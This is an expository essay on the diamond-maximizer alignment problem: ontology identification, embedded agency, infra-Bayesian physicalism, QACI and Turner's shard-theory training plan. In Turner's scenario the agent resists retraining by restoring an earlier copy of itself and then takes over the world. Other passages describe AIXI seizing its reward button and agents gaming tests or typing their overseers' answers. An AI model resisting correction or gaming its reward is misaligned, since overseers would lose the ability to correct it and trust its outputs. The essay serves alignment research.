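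What nineteenth-century chemists meant by "carbon" might not give the agent a usable definition. Weisberg, Needham and Hendry (2026), in *Notes to Philosophy of Chemistry*, quote an 1869 text that ties each element to a single atomic weight, which belongs to carbon itself and not to coal or diamond. The atomic weight of natural carbon is about 12.01, an average over its isotopes. No individual carbon atom has that weight, so an agent that looked for atoms of exactly that weight would find no carbon.

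Most people would not care which of the three rules the agent adopted, since each leads to plenty of diamond. Yudkowsky compares the isotope question with one that people do care about, whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can easily use the word "person". Once they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees share some of them with humans, they have to decide which parts matter. More facts about brains can inform that decision, but their earlier use of the word does not determine it.

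## Carrying the goal over to a new model of the world

AIXI-atomic fails because its hypotheses and its goal can only describe classical atoms. A programmer could instead let the agent replace its model when it no longer fits the evidence, and have the agent translate its goal into each new model. Yudkowsky uses the term "rebinding" for attaching an old goal to the right things in a new model. He writes on Arbital that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for rebinding, but de Blanc's 2011 paper contains one that works for very small models.

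### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. Both the move and the observation can be random. The old and new models may have different states, but they must have the same possible actions and observations.

The goal gives a value to each state of the old model. To use it in the new model, the agent needs a map, φ, which gives the probability that a new state s corresponds to each old state t. The value of s is then:

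U_new(s) = the sum, over all old states t, of φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

The map φ has to depend only on how the models behave, because the labels on their states mean nothing. If the models were identical apart from the labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and it should come close to this if they were nearly identical. De Blanc expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

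The method therefore looks for the map under which each model best predicts the other. It also needs a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. To test the pair, start in a new state, translate it with φ, take an action in the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should match what the new model predicts for that action. The same test applies in the other direction, and translated states should also produce the right observations. The best φ and ψ minimize this penalty:

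the sum, over all actions x, of D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)

plus D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the probabilities of moving between states after action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are the probabilities of each observation. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over all starting states. It measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. If an outcome is certain and the translation gives it probability q, D is log₂(1/q), which is 0 when q is 1, 1 when q is one half, and infinite when q is 0.

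### The corridor

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. Intuitively it should still go to the right end, though one could make a weak case for stopping one step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

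A program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

| New position | Corresponding old position | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as it should. The observations identify the two ends. The new middle position matches the old second and third positions equally well, so the map splits it almost evenly between them.

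The translation is less accurate than this result suggests. Suppose the agent moves right from the middle to position 4. If we instead translate its starting position into the old model, move right there and translate back, position 4 gets a probability of only 0.36, and position 5 gets 0.50. De Blanc notes that translating a state and back nearly recovers the original. That is true at the ends, but the middle position comes back as itself only 28 percent of the time.

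None of this matters for a goal about the right end. For a goal of staying in the left half of the corridor, the middle position would be worth 0.503, which also seems reasonable. Some blurring is unavoidable, because a ψ that sent each old position to a single new one would cover only four of the five new positions. Every move into the fifth would then have probability zero and an infinite penalty.

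### From corridors to carbon

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open how to handle continuous models, steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors. The slowness would not matter on a hypercomputer. De Blanc suggests that in practice a programmer could define the goal for one understandable model and have a program translate it into all the others before the agent starts. If the translation worked for every possible program, it would supply the diamond counts that Mennen's formula needs.

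LessWrong readers discussed Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* in May 2011. One thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature." Another liked the idea of matching models by their behaviour but saw no reason to use the Kullback-Leibler divergence in particular, which is not symmetrical. If the true probabilities are 50 and 50 percent and the prediction is 99 and 1, the penalty is 2.3 bits. If they are swapped, it is 0.9 bits. A different measure could favour a different map, and therefore a different goal.

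Suppose the old model consists of classical atoms and the new one of nuclei and electrons. The method would compare whole worlds, not individual atoms. That could be enough to carry the goal over, because the value of a world in the new model would be the average diamond count of the classical worlds it translates to. Carbon-12 and carbon-13 behave so similarly in chemistry that both would probably translate to classical carbon, so the agent would count both.

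But the penalty weights every state equally, no matter how rarely it occurs. A nuclear model includes an enormous number of states that resemble the inside of a star, where the classical atomic model predicts almost nothing. The best map overall might fit those states slightly better and fit the states found in jewellery shops worse. The method would need to give more weight to the conditions in which the old model worked.

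Radioactivity causes another problem. In the classical model, carbon never turns into nitrogen, but real carbon-14 does, so an exact translation would give a real event probability zero. The search could avoid the infinite penalty only by blurring the two elements together slightly. A small blur would do no harm here, but the search would add it only to keep the penalty finite, regardless of what the programmers meant by carbon.

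The method also cannot distinguish two states that behave identically. Suppose the old model includes a sealed vault that holds either diamond or graphite, and its contents never affect anything else. Swapping the two in the map leaves the penalty unchanged, so the translated goal may assign the value of diamond to graphite. Most diamonds do affect other things, for example by scratching glass, and the map would have to preserve those effects.

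Pärnpuu's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), classes the step from atoms to subatomic particles as a change in a model's level of detail, as distinct from a change of context. It also discusses goals whose object turns out not to exist, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. De Blanc's method cannot flag such a case, because it returns the best available map even if nothing in the new model is a good match. The programmer would therefore have to decide how large a penalty should make the agent stop and ask for help.

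### A language that programmers can read

Translating the goal would be easier if the programmers knew what form the new model would take. AIXI-atomic fixed the physics, but the programmers could instead fix only the language in which the agent writes its hypotheses. On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests a language in which every computable sequence of observations has an explanation, but not every program counts as one.

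His example is the dynamic Bayesian network, the kind of model Hibbard's agent learned. A program can trace a camera reading back to its causes in such a network. Yudkowsky believes these networks can represent any Turing machine with limited memory, so choosing them would rule out very few possible laws of physics.

A richer language might also have objects, and categories that group similar ones. The hope is that the simplest accurate description of our world in this language would already contain a category for diamond, perhaps as number 803,844 on a list the programmers know how to find.

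As with Hibbard's networks, though, the agent's best model might describe a computer that simulates the world. Suppose a direct description of the world takes 3,000 bits in the readable language. In another programming language the description takes 2,000 bits, and describing a machine that runs that language takes 500. The indirect description is then 2,500 bits long, so the agent initially gives it 2^500 (about 10^150) times as much weight as the direct one. Both make the same predictions, so no observation will change that ratio.

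The agent would then have a readable model of a computer, but the diamonds would be hidden in the program that the computer runs. In this example, the agent would prefer the direct description only if it is less than 500 digits longer than the shortest program in the other language. The programmers could choose a language in which computers take longer to describe, but they would need to know the true physics to check that the added length was enough.

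### Describing diamond, or asking

Even if the agent's model is readable, something has to find diamond in it. Arbital suggests searching for a detailed pattern of objects, each made of six things of one kind, six of a second and six of a third, and each joined to four similar objects in a tetrahedron by sharing things of the first kind. The objects are carbon atoms, and the three kinds of things are electrons, protons and neutrons. The pattern excludes silicon. Read literally, it also excludes carbon-13, which has seven neutrons, but that is easy to fix.

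The agent can repeat the search whenever its model changes, and the programmers don't need to know which category will turn out to be diamond. But they must guess how the model will represent diamond, because the pattern would match nothing in a model built from quantum fields, or in one that treats each gemstone as a single object.

The search could instead start from the evidence that diamonds leave. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a way to locate things inside a model by looking for the reason parts of its output are correlated. For instance, a stone's hardness and its X-ray pattern are correlated because both depend on how its atoms are arranged. ARC expects the same ideas to apply to finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

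Searching for causes has a weakness that Arbital calls "Christiano's hack." If the agent can reason about distant superintelligences, those superintelligences could simulate many copies of it and show them the same pictures of diamonds. The most probable cause of the pictures would then be a simulation whose contents the superintelligences control. Only the hard version of the diamond problem includes such rivals.

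When a search finds several candidates, Yudkowsky would rather have the agent ask its programmers which one they meant than average over the candidates. Suppose the agent gives equal probabilities to "diamond" meaning diamond and meaning crystalline silicon, and can make either 6 tonnes of diamond or 10 tonnes of silicon. Averaging over the two meanings, it values the diamond at 3 tonnes and the silicon at 5, so it makes silicon. A single question would prevent this, and asking would also settle whether carbon-13 counts, which the old goal leaves open.

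But the agent has to know whom to ask. If its goal defines programmers as certain arrangements of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can't identify the programmers any more than it can identify diamonds. It could search for them by description, as the agents that caused its code to exist, but this is the same kind of search that produced the ambiguity. The programmers could define an answer as whatever arrives from a particular keyboard, but the agent might then find it easier to type the answers itself.

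A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the regress would arise. If an agent learned what a programmer is from its observations, it could use the same mechanism again after its physics changed, and its beliefs about programmers would probably adjust on their own. People could still recognize their colleagues after physicists discovered the nucleus, for example. This is a good reply to designs in which someone writes the definition of a programmer by hand. But it assumes that the agent has a reliable way to learn what a word refers to, which the programmers could have used to teach it "diamond" in the first place.

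### Several levels of detail

So far, the problem has come from new physics. A realistic machine would run into it sooner, because it would not have enough computing power to represent everything as atoms. It would model an aircraft in terms of wings and a chemical reaction in terms of atoms, while also representing the fact that the wings are made of atoms.

Suppose such a machine starts with a list of the atoms in every diamond it owns. A one-carat stone takes about 10^22 entries. The machine then works out that it can plan just as well with one entry per stone, recording the material and the weight. A rule that counts type-6 objects now returns zero, even though the machine has learned nothing new about carbon. Yudkowsky expects a machine to find more efficient ways to represent diamonds much earlier than it makes discoveries about what they are made of.

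Keeping both levels would help only if the machine could move between them. An entry that reads "diamond ring" doesn't specify how many carbon atoms the ring contains, so the machine needs probabilities for the details it hasn't filled in. It also has to revise the entry if a closer look shows that the stone is moissanite. Arbital states that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such models, even with infinite computing power. Its notes suggest starting with only two levels, perhaps for a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. One level would describe the addition and the other the logic gates.

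### When two models must share a concept

Several researchers have since proved theorems about when concepts carry over from one model to another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two models that make the same predictions about two observations but may use different hidden variables. They assume that in each model, once the values of the hidden variables are known, one observation gives no further information about the other. They then ask when a hidden variable in the first model is a function of those in the second, for every second model that meets these conditions.

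A concept from the first model can always be recovered from the second if each observation alone is enough to work out the concept's value. The temperature of a gas is an example, because a small sample from either end of the container reveals it. Anything that each observation reveals on its own has to pass through whatever connects the two, so the second model's hidden variables must contain it. The condition is also necessary, because the second model could use either observation as its hidden variable, and the concept has to be recoverable in both cases.

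This can apply to diamond. Suppose a stone is equally likely to be diamond or moissanite. It is broken in two and each half is tested, with each test independently giving the wrong answer 1 percent of the time. One test reduces the uncertainty about the material from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that any hidden variables that fully explain why the tests agree must leave at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the material. A future theory of physics could describe the stone in a completely unfamiliar way, but that description would still contain the difference between diamond and moissanite.

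The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but someone still has to find it. The theorem covers only concepts that leave evidence in at least two places, which excludes the contents of a sealed vault. The guarantee also depends on the tests continuing to work, so it no longer holds if an agent invents a coating that keeps both tests from identifying the material. An agent looking for easy ways to score highly is especially likely to invent one.

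Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends this kind of result to whole systems of concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares it to organizing an information desk. Clerks store answers in notebooks and, for each visitor, fetch every notebook relevant to the visitor's questions. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible. Questions about whether a stone scratches glass and how it scatters X-rays would share a notebook on what the stone is made of. Eisenstat proved that two sufficiently well-organized sets of notebooks must contain approximately matching concepts.

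In the ideal case, a notebook's contents can be reconstructed from any one of the questions it helps to answer. Each concept, together with the more general ones above it, then has an exact counterpart in the other library. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this.

The world may not be so well organized. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, illustrates one strong version of the theory with sums of dice rolls and asks for less artificial examples. Visual scenes may not fit that version, because large and small features overlap. A few points on a branch reveal something about the shape of the whole tree, so the concepts of the branch and the tree are hard to separate. In another example, two good descriptions of a random walk divide it at different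 points, and each variable in one corresponds to a few variables in the other. A translated diamond goal might likewise depend on several new concepts, none of which means "diamond" by itself.

Other results concern the form of the translation. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study how to infer a person's values from their feedback. They prove that a model with different concepts can replace the person's own if a linear translation connects the two and fits what the person believes after each observation. If the feedback is also varied enough, it determines the person's values without ambiguity. In a linear translation, each of the person's concepts is a weighted sum of the model's. For example, if the model counts carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms in diamonds separately, adding the two gives the person's count of carbon atoms in diamonds.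 If the model records only whether a material is carbon and whether its atoms have four neighbours, no weighted sum gives the person's concept of diamond, because neither property counts towards being diamond without the other.

Allowing every possible translation would be worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine a test much like de Blanc's. Researchers use it to find out whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. They map the network's internal states to the algorithm's, change a state, and check whether both respond in the same way. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

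A hypercomputer that searched every possible translation could therefore find one that matched perfectly but had nothing to do with diamonds. Limiting the search to simple translations would help. Sutter and colleagues found that as the language models' training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. But too strict a limit could exclude the correct translation, and they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

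## When the computer is part of the world it acts on

Nearly every agent discussed so far runs on a computer that nothing outside it could damage. In the hard version of the diamond problem, the program runs on a physical machine that the agent could break, rearrange or turn into diamond.

Suppose the programmers have solved ontology identification, so the agent can correctly calculate the amount of diamond under every hypothesis. Its computer is in a steel cabinet in a diamond factory, where the agent controls a press, a crane and an anvil on a chain. Over the years it could make 1,000 tonnes of diamond. The cabinet also contains a tonne of graphite, and the quickest way to reach it is to drop the anvil on the cabinet, which would destroy the computer.

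### The anvil problem

If the agent drops the anvil, it destroys its own processors and makes no diamond. But a Cartesian agent may expect to make 1,001 tonnes, 1 from the graphite and 1,000 from carrying on as before.

The mistake comes from the form of the agent's hypotheses. A hypothesis can describe the cabinet down to the last transistor and correctly predict that the anvil will crush it. But the agent's commands enter the simulated world from outside, for instance as voltages on the wire to the crane. If the anvil misses the wire, the simulated crane keeps receiving commands after the cabinet is crushed.

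Alignment researchers call this the anvil problem. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) works through possible repairs in a dialogue between a critic and a defender of AIXI. The defender's best point is that the agent could learn from experience that its body matters.

AIXI's list does include programs in which the crane ignores every command after the anvil falls. If these programs have a total probability of p, dropping the anvil has an expected yield of (1 − p) × 1,001 tonnes. This is less than 1,000 once p is above about 0.001, so even a very small doubt would save the machine. But a Cartesian agent doesn't infer from the crushing of the processors that commands will stop working, so the hypothesis needs an extra rule to say so. If that rule takes 20 binary digits to write down, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the simpler one, and nothing the agent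 has seen so far favours it.

Engineers could give the agent evidence that its crane depends on its chips by disabling a few chips at a time and letting it watch the crane falter. Bensinger's defender suggests similar lessons, with small punishments as the agent approaches danger. The critic answers that some dangers come without warning, that damage to the agent's memory might erase the lesson, and that the agent would learn to fear only what its programmers recognize as dangerous. Punishments would not deter an agent that only counts diamonds, but it could still learn from watching the crane falter.

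One reader of the essay imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places. The agent could destroy one, discover that it could no longer see or act there, and take better care of the rest. Another reader pointed out that small children would also maim themselves if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger accepted that the criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually developed one.

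Nobody has proved that a Cartesian agent must destroy itself. However, to survive, it would need to have seen the right kinds of partial damage first, because an agent that runs on a single cabinet of hardware cannot learn from destroying its last processor.

### Rewriting the program and building successors

A Cartesian hypothesis can imitate the agent's death by predicting that its commands will stop working. Changes to the agent's program are harder to imitate. Suppose an agent expects to make 1,000 tonnes of diamond, but could delete its utility function to free disk space for geological maps that would lead it to 2 more tonnes. A Cartesian agent would expect 1,002 tonnes if it did so, since AIXI's rule assumes that whatever chooses its later actions will still be maximizing diamond, but without the utility function the machine might never make another diamond.

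The same assumption leaves out the benefit of an upgrade. A better planning program might raise the factory's output from 1,000 tonnes to 3,000. But the rule already assumes the best possible action at every later step, so it gives the agent no reason to become better at choosing. Ring and Orseau's agents did learn to protect their code, but an infinitely fast computer outside the world ran that code.

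A finite agent such as AIXI-tl has a further difficulty, because none of its hypotheses can simulate it. To choose one action, AIXI-tl may have to run every program on its list, which takes more steps than any single program is allowed. If two identical AIXI-tl machines stood side by side and an anvil crushed one of them, the other could not infer from their similarity that the same might happen to it.

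A diamond maximizer would also have good reason to build successors, such as probes that make diamond around other stars. It can check a simple probe by simulating it. But if a successor is at least as capable as the agent, the agent needs some other reason to trust that the successor will keep making diamond. Bensinger expects an AIXI running on an indestructible hypercomputer would soon learn not to build Cartesian successors, because they would keep wrecking themselves.

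Finally, the agent may have to deal with others that can predict its actions. Suppose a trader will deliver 100 tonnes of carbon today, but only if it predicts that the agent will send 10 tonnes back tomorrow. Once the carbon has arrived, sending any back would only reduce the amount of diamond the agent can make, so an agent that decides tomorrow on that basis will keep all of it. The trader foresees this and delivers nothing, and the agent misses a net gain of 90 tonnes.

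Yudkowsky calls such cases Newcomblike problems. A physical machine would also face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts it could work out from what it already knows if it had enough time.

### Hypercomputers that can reason about one another

The hypercomputers in the world that Christiano suggested, between the easy and hard versions, are called reflective oracles.

An ordinary prediction device would lead to a contradiction if it were part of the world it predicts. Suppose it could predict the output of any program, including programs that use the device. A program could then use the device to predict its own output and output the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

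A reflective oracle avoids this by answering whether a program will output 1 with a probability above a given number. If the probability equals that number, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose the contrary program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, with the oracle answering yes half the time.

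*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes how researchers at MIRI gave AIXI's hypotheses access to such an oracle. AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so its hypotheses never include a world that contains an AIXI. The version with an oracle is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, which can include worlds containing several of these agents. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach that researchers may have undervalued. An ordinary computer can approximate the agent with guesses that converge over time, which is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself.

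In Christiano's world, the agent in the factory could reason about a trader as powerful as itself. But nobody there would ever need a faster computer, so that world is a poor setting for studying how an agent should judge an upgrade. Wyeth and Hutter call this the serious limitation of the approach, because it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own improvement. The oracle would not help count diamonds either, because it answers questions about what programs output, not what the output means.

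### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI inside the world is to make it predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Its hypotheses then become programs that output the whole history, including its actions. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove that it does.

They prove that the new agent can fail in about the simplest world possible, such as one with a lamp that lights up whenever the agent sends a 1 and stays dark whenever it sends a 0. AIXI would learn this rule quickly. But for some infinitely long sequences of actions, the new agent never becomes permanently confident that the lamp will follow the rule, even though it always has. A program's weight depends on how well it predicts the actions as well as the lamp, so a program that correctly predicts an unusual action can gain weight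 just before it makes a wrong prediction about the lamp.

The proof uses a worst-case sequence of actions. An agent choosing its own actions might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave badly in a reasonable world. They also show that if the agent rescales its probabilities so that they always add up to 1, it eventually learns any world without randomness, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this extends to worlds with randomness, but the question is open.

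In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed a more extreme model in which the agent is nothing but some digits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a complete universe, including the agent itself and any other agents it might meet. If the true universe is among these hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge on the truth. This condition is hard to satisfy when two agents interact, because each has to predict the other's predictions about itself, and so on without end. The paper presents agents that satisfy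 it and can therefore predict each other consistently.

Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose the diamond factory shares a furnace with a machine that makes gold using the same planning program. If both maintain the furnace, each makes 3 tonnes of its product. If both neglect it, each makes 1. If only one neglects it, that machine makes 5 and the other makes nothing. Whatever the gold machine does, the factory makes more diamond by neglecting the furnace. But if the two will make the same choice with probability q, then on average:

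maintaining the furnace yields 3q

neglecting it yields q + 5 × (1 − q)

Maintaining the furnace is better when q is above 5/7. This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Its critics object that maintaining the furnace doesn't cause the other machine to do the same. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into an approximate equilibrium, in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the other agents are.

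These theorems concern how an agent should form beliefs and make choices when it is part of the world. A diamond maximizer also needs a way to count diamonds, which the theorems do not provide. The agents maximize rewards that arrive with their observations, so even one that predicted itself and all its rivals perfectly would still leave an iron bar on the weighing machine if that raised its reward.

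### Goals about computations

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have proposed a theory that covers both beliefs and goals. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022) as a theory of learning for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An agent inside the world can never assume this, because it can't hold a full description of something larger than itself.

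An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may leave some probabilities unspecified, and the agent judges each plan by the worst case the hypothesis allows. Suppose the hypothesis only limits the probability of graphite in a hill to between 0.4 and 0.9. If mining the hill would yield 8 tonnes of diamond with graphite and none without it, the worst case is a probability of 0.4, which gives an average of 3.2 tonnes. An agent that could make 5 tonnes from a forest instead would choose the forest.

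In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and what every program on a long list would output. One hypothesis may describe the universe in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the universe's physical state would be different had the program's output been different.

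Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp in the world is lit with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and 0.9 if it is 1. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so the bridge transform gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the universe is not running the program. If the lamp always matched the output, the universe would certainly be running the program. If the lamp were equally likely to be lit in both cases, it would provide no evidence that the universe was running the program.

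This lets the agent find itself in the world by looking for where the universe runs the agent's own program. Once the anvil has crushed the cabinet, the universe no longer runs that program, and the program's later choices have no effect. The agent can therefore predict its own destruction from ordinary physics. It also has little reason to expect strange events when someone throws a towel over its camera, because a law of physics with a special exception for one camera would be long and contrived, whereas a Cartesian hypothesis can include such an exception in a few digits.

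The agent's utility function can depend only on what programs output and on which facts about those outputs the physical world determines. It can't refer directly to atoms, since each hypothesis may describe the physical world differently. A goal about diamond therefore has to be expressed as a goal about computations.

Kosoy and Appel sketch how to do this. The programmer chooses a theory of physics in which diamond has an exact definition, such as quantum mechanics without relativity, and writes a program that simulates it. A history containing diamond counts as real if the universe runs the computations that simulate that history. If the true physics turned out to be unfamiliar, the goal would still apply, provided that it carried out the same computations. The agent's score would be that of the best history the universe runs.

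This is probably the closest anyone has come to a written definition of a diamond maximizer that is part of its world, and AIXI-atomic had nothing like it, but it is still a sketch. Kosoy and Appel do not know what to do if the chosen theory of physics involves randomness. Their mathematics covers only finite sets so far, and they see no obvious way to define a counterpart of AIXI. It is also unclear whether our universe would count as running such a theory if it obeys the theory only approximately. When the theory is incomplete, they suggest leaving some of its steps open, but they haven't worked this out for diamond.

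Another problem is that the theory assigns value to computations wherever they happen. An agent might be able to satisfy the goal by running a detailed simulation of a world full of diamond on a large computer, much as the glider maximizer could simulate its gliders on a laptop. Simulating an atom normally takes far more than one atom of hardware, so making real diamond might take fewer resources. But a perfect crystal has a repeating structure, which makes it unusually easy to simulate.

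Kosoy considers the strongest objection to be the monotonicity principle, which follows from the mathematics. Roughly, running more computations in the universe can never make the agent worse off. The destruction of everything is therefore always the worst possible outcome, although most people can imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. This is a serious problem for a theory of human values, but it matters much less for diamond, because a world can't contain less than zero diamond.

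### Pointing to a person

Tamsin Leake, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, proposes a plan called QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), in which the formula locates a person's answer to a question instead of carbon atoms. Leake explains it in a dialogue between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*.

A computer generates a file of several gigabytes of random digits, and a person opens it. The person has promised to spend about a week on any readable question in the file and save an answer. The file contains only noise, but the formula calculates what the person would have written if the file had contained a question.

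The formula considers every universe that a program could compute from some starting state, giving more weight to simpler starting states. In each universe, it searches for short, fast programs that can extract the random file from the state of the world and rebuild that state with a different file in its place. It then replaces the file with a request for a good way of scoring the AI's possible actions, computes the universe forward, and finds the answer, which must be a mathematical rule. The AI takes the action that scores highest on average over the places where the formula found the file.

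The file is random so that it will be hard to find anywhere else. A one-gigabyte file has 8 billion binary digits, so the weight of a program that simply contained the file would be halved about 8 billion times. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, identify our world using additional files, which might include a copy of Wikipedia. The formula doesn't have to specify what a computer or a person is made of.

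A common complaint about QACI is that nobody could compute it. *all we need is a pointer* (2024) replies that the AI only has to make good guesses about the result, just as people can guess what a friend would say without simulating the friend's brain. The complaint is even weaker for the diamond problem, which assumes unlimited computing power.

*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* calls maximizing diamond a harder problem than alignment, because it requires a definition of diamond that still works after changes in physics. It also says QACI would solve the diamond problem if the people answering the questions wanted diamond. But those people would still have to write a rule that scores actions by how much diamond they lead to, which was the programmers' original task. They would have much more time for it, since they could use each answer to request another week of work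 and pass on their notes. The extra time may well help, but the rule itself is still unknown.

QACI also postpones the anvil problem. Leake admits that the AI might "drop an anvil on its own head" if it could act freely, because its design does not treat it as part of the world. The proposed AI therefore runs in a sealed box, outputs a single action and stops. Leake expects that action to build a better AI that can look after itself. A reader objected that this would work only if the first AI were enormously capable, which rules out starting with a weaker system and improving it gradually.

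Leake is most concerned about rivals. A distant superintelligence might create copies of the random file in worlds it controls and supply its own answers, or someone might launch a dangerous AI during the imagined week. The formula gives more weight to answers that appear soon after the question, and each answer must carry a signature. Leake and Persson require that people can compute this signature but that it would take the AI too much computation by any method. They leave the choice of such a function open, and none exists for an AI running on a hypercomputer.

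## Training an agent to want diamonds instead of defining them

People want diamonds even though they can't write a rule that finds carbon atoms in an unfamiliar model of the world. An agent might also learn to want diamonds from examples and rewards, so nobody would have to write the rule. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes in detail how such training might go.

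Turner sets an easier target than Yudkowsky's original problem, which is to make about as much diamond as is physically possible. Turner wants an AI that makes a lot of diamonds and may also care about other things. In a note from December 2022, Turner says the plan does not aim at a diamond maximizer, because getting an agent to settle on a single quantity seems extremely hard. The AI in Turner's story eventually takes over the world and kills everyone. Turner accepts this outcome because the exercise only tests whether training can give an AI a chosen goal.

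### Turner's training plan

The plan relies on shard theory, which explains an agent's values as a collection of learned influences on its decisions. Each influence, or shard, becomes active in particular situations. For example, a person might want pretzels when a bag is nearby and never think of them otherwise.

In the first stage of training, a large neural network learns to predict images, text and other data, and then to control a robot by imitating people in a simulation. The data contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the people walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the network to form its own concept of diamond during this stage. This assumes that different learners tend to form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem supports that assumption for concepts that leave evidence in more than one place.

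The trainers then reward the robot for approaching a diamond. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the network to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Because the network already has a concept of diamonds, Turner expects the easiest adjustment to be linking that concept to movement, roughly "if a diamond is near, go to it."

The same rewards would strengthen a rule like "go to shiny things." So the trainers sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, a shiny white object or five chairs, and penalize the robot for approaching the substitute. If half the shiny objects are not diamonds, a robot that approaches all of them gets as many penalties as rewards, while one that approaches only diamonds gets no penalties. The robot does not yet know that it is in training, so it cannot pretend to have the right preferences.

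The agent then trains on harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, that always end with a diamond. These tasks teach it to plan, but they also produce shards for winning games and gaining power. The diamond shard should still grow the most, because a diamond is present at every reward. The trainers also offer the agent lotteries, penalizing it for taking two guaranteed diamonds and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. An agent that learns to prefer the gamble is closer to maximizing the expected number of diamonds.

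Eventually the agent understands its own training. It predicts that some further adjustments would make it care less about diamonds and therefore make fewer of them. So it guards against such changes, for instance by restoring an earlier copy of itself.

The agent's shards still conflict at times. Seeing a nearby diamond might distract it from a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it collected the distant diamonds first, it could look at the nearby one afterwards, so a more consistent plan would serve both shards. Turner calls this kind of settlement a "values handshake" and expects it to leave the agent with a stable utility function in which diamonds dominate.

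### Why reward need not become the goal

AIXI would seize the reward button if trained this way. But a trained network need not make reward its goal, as Turner argued in the essay Cohen's interviewers cited. If the robot approached the stone because it recognized a diamond, the reward strengthens its tendency to act for that reason.

By the time the agent understands where its rewards come from, it should already want diamonds. It would then judge a plan to seize the button by how many diamonds would result, and reject the plan. Turner expects the agent to also want reward, but less than it wants diamonds.

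The plan also avoids arguments about definitions. The agent steers towards typical diamonds, and nobody has to decide in advance whether lonsdaleite counts.

The trainers never reward the agent for making a diamond. They supply every diamond, so the agent might learn to want diamonds near itself without wanting to create them around other stars. The trainers could reward production instead, but they would then have to check what the agent had made.

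Turner does not require the rewards to be perfect. If a trainer accidentally rewards the robot while it is turning away from a wall, this slightly strengthens a habit of turning away from walls, which does little harm. This is a good answer for random mistakes but not for consistent ones, as with Demski's labelled stones, because more trials would not correct them.

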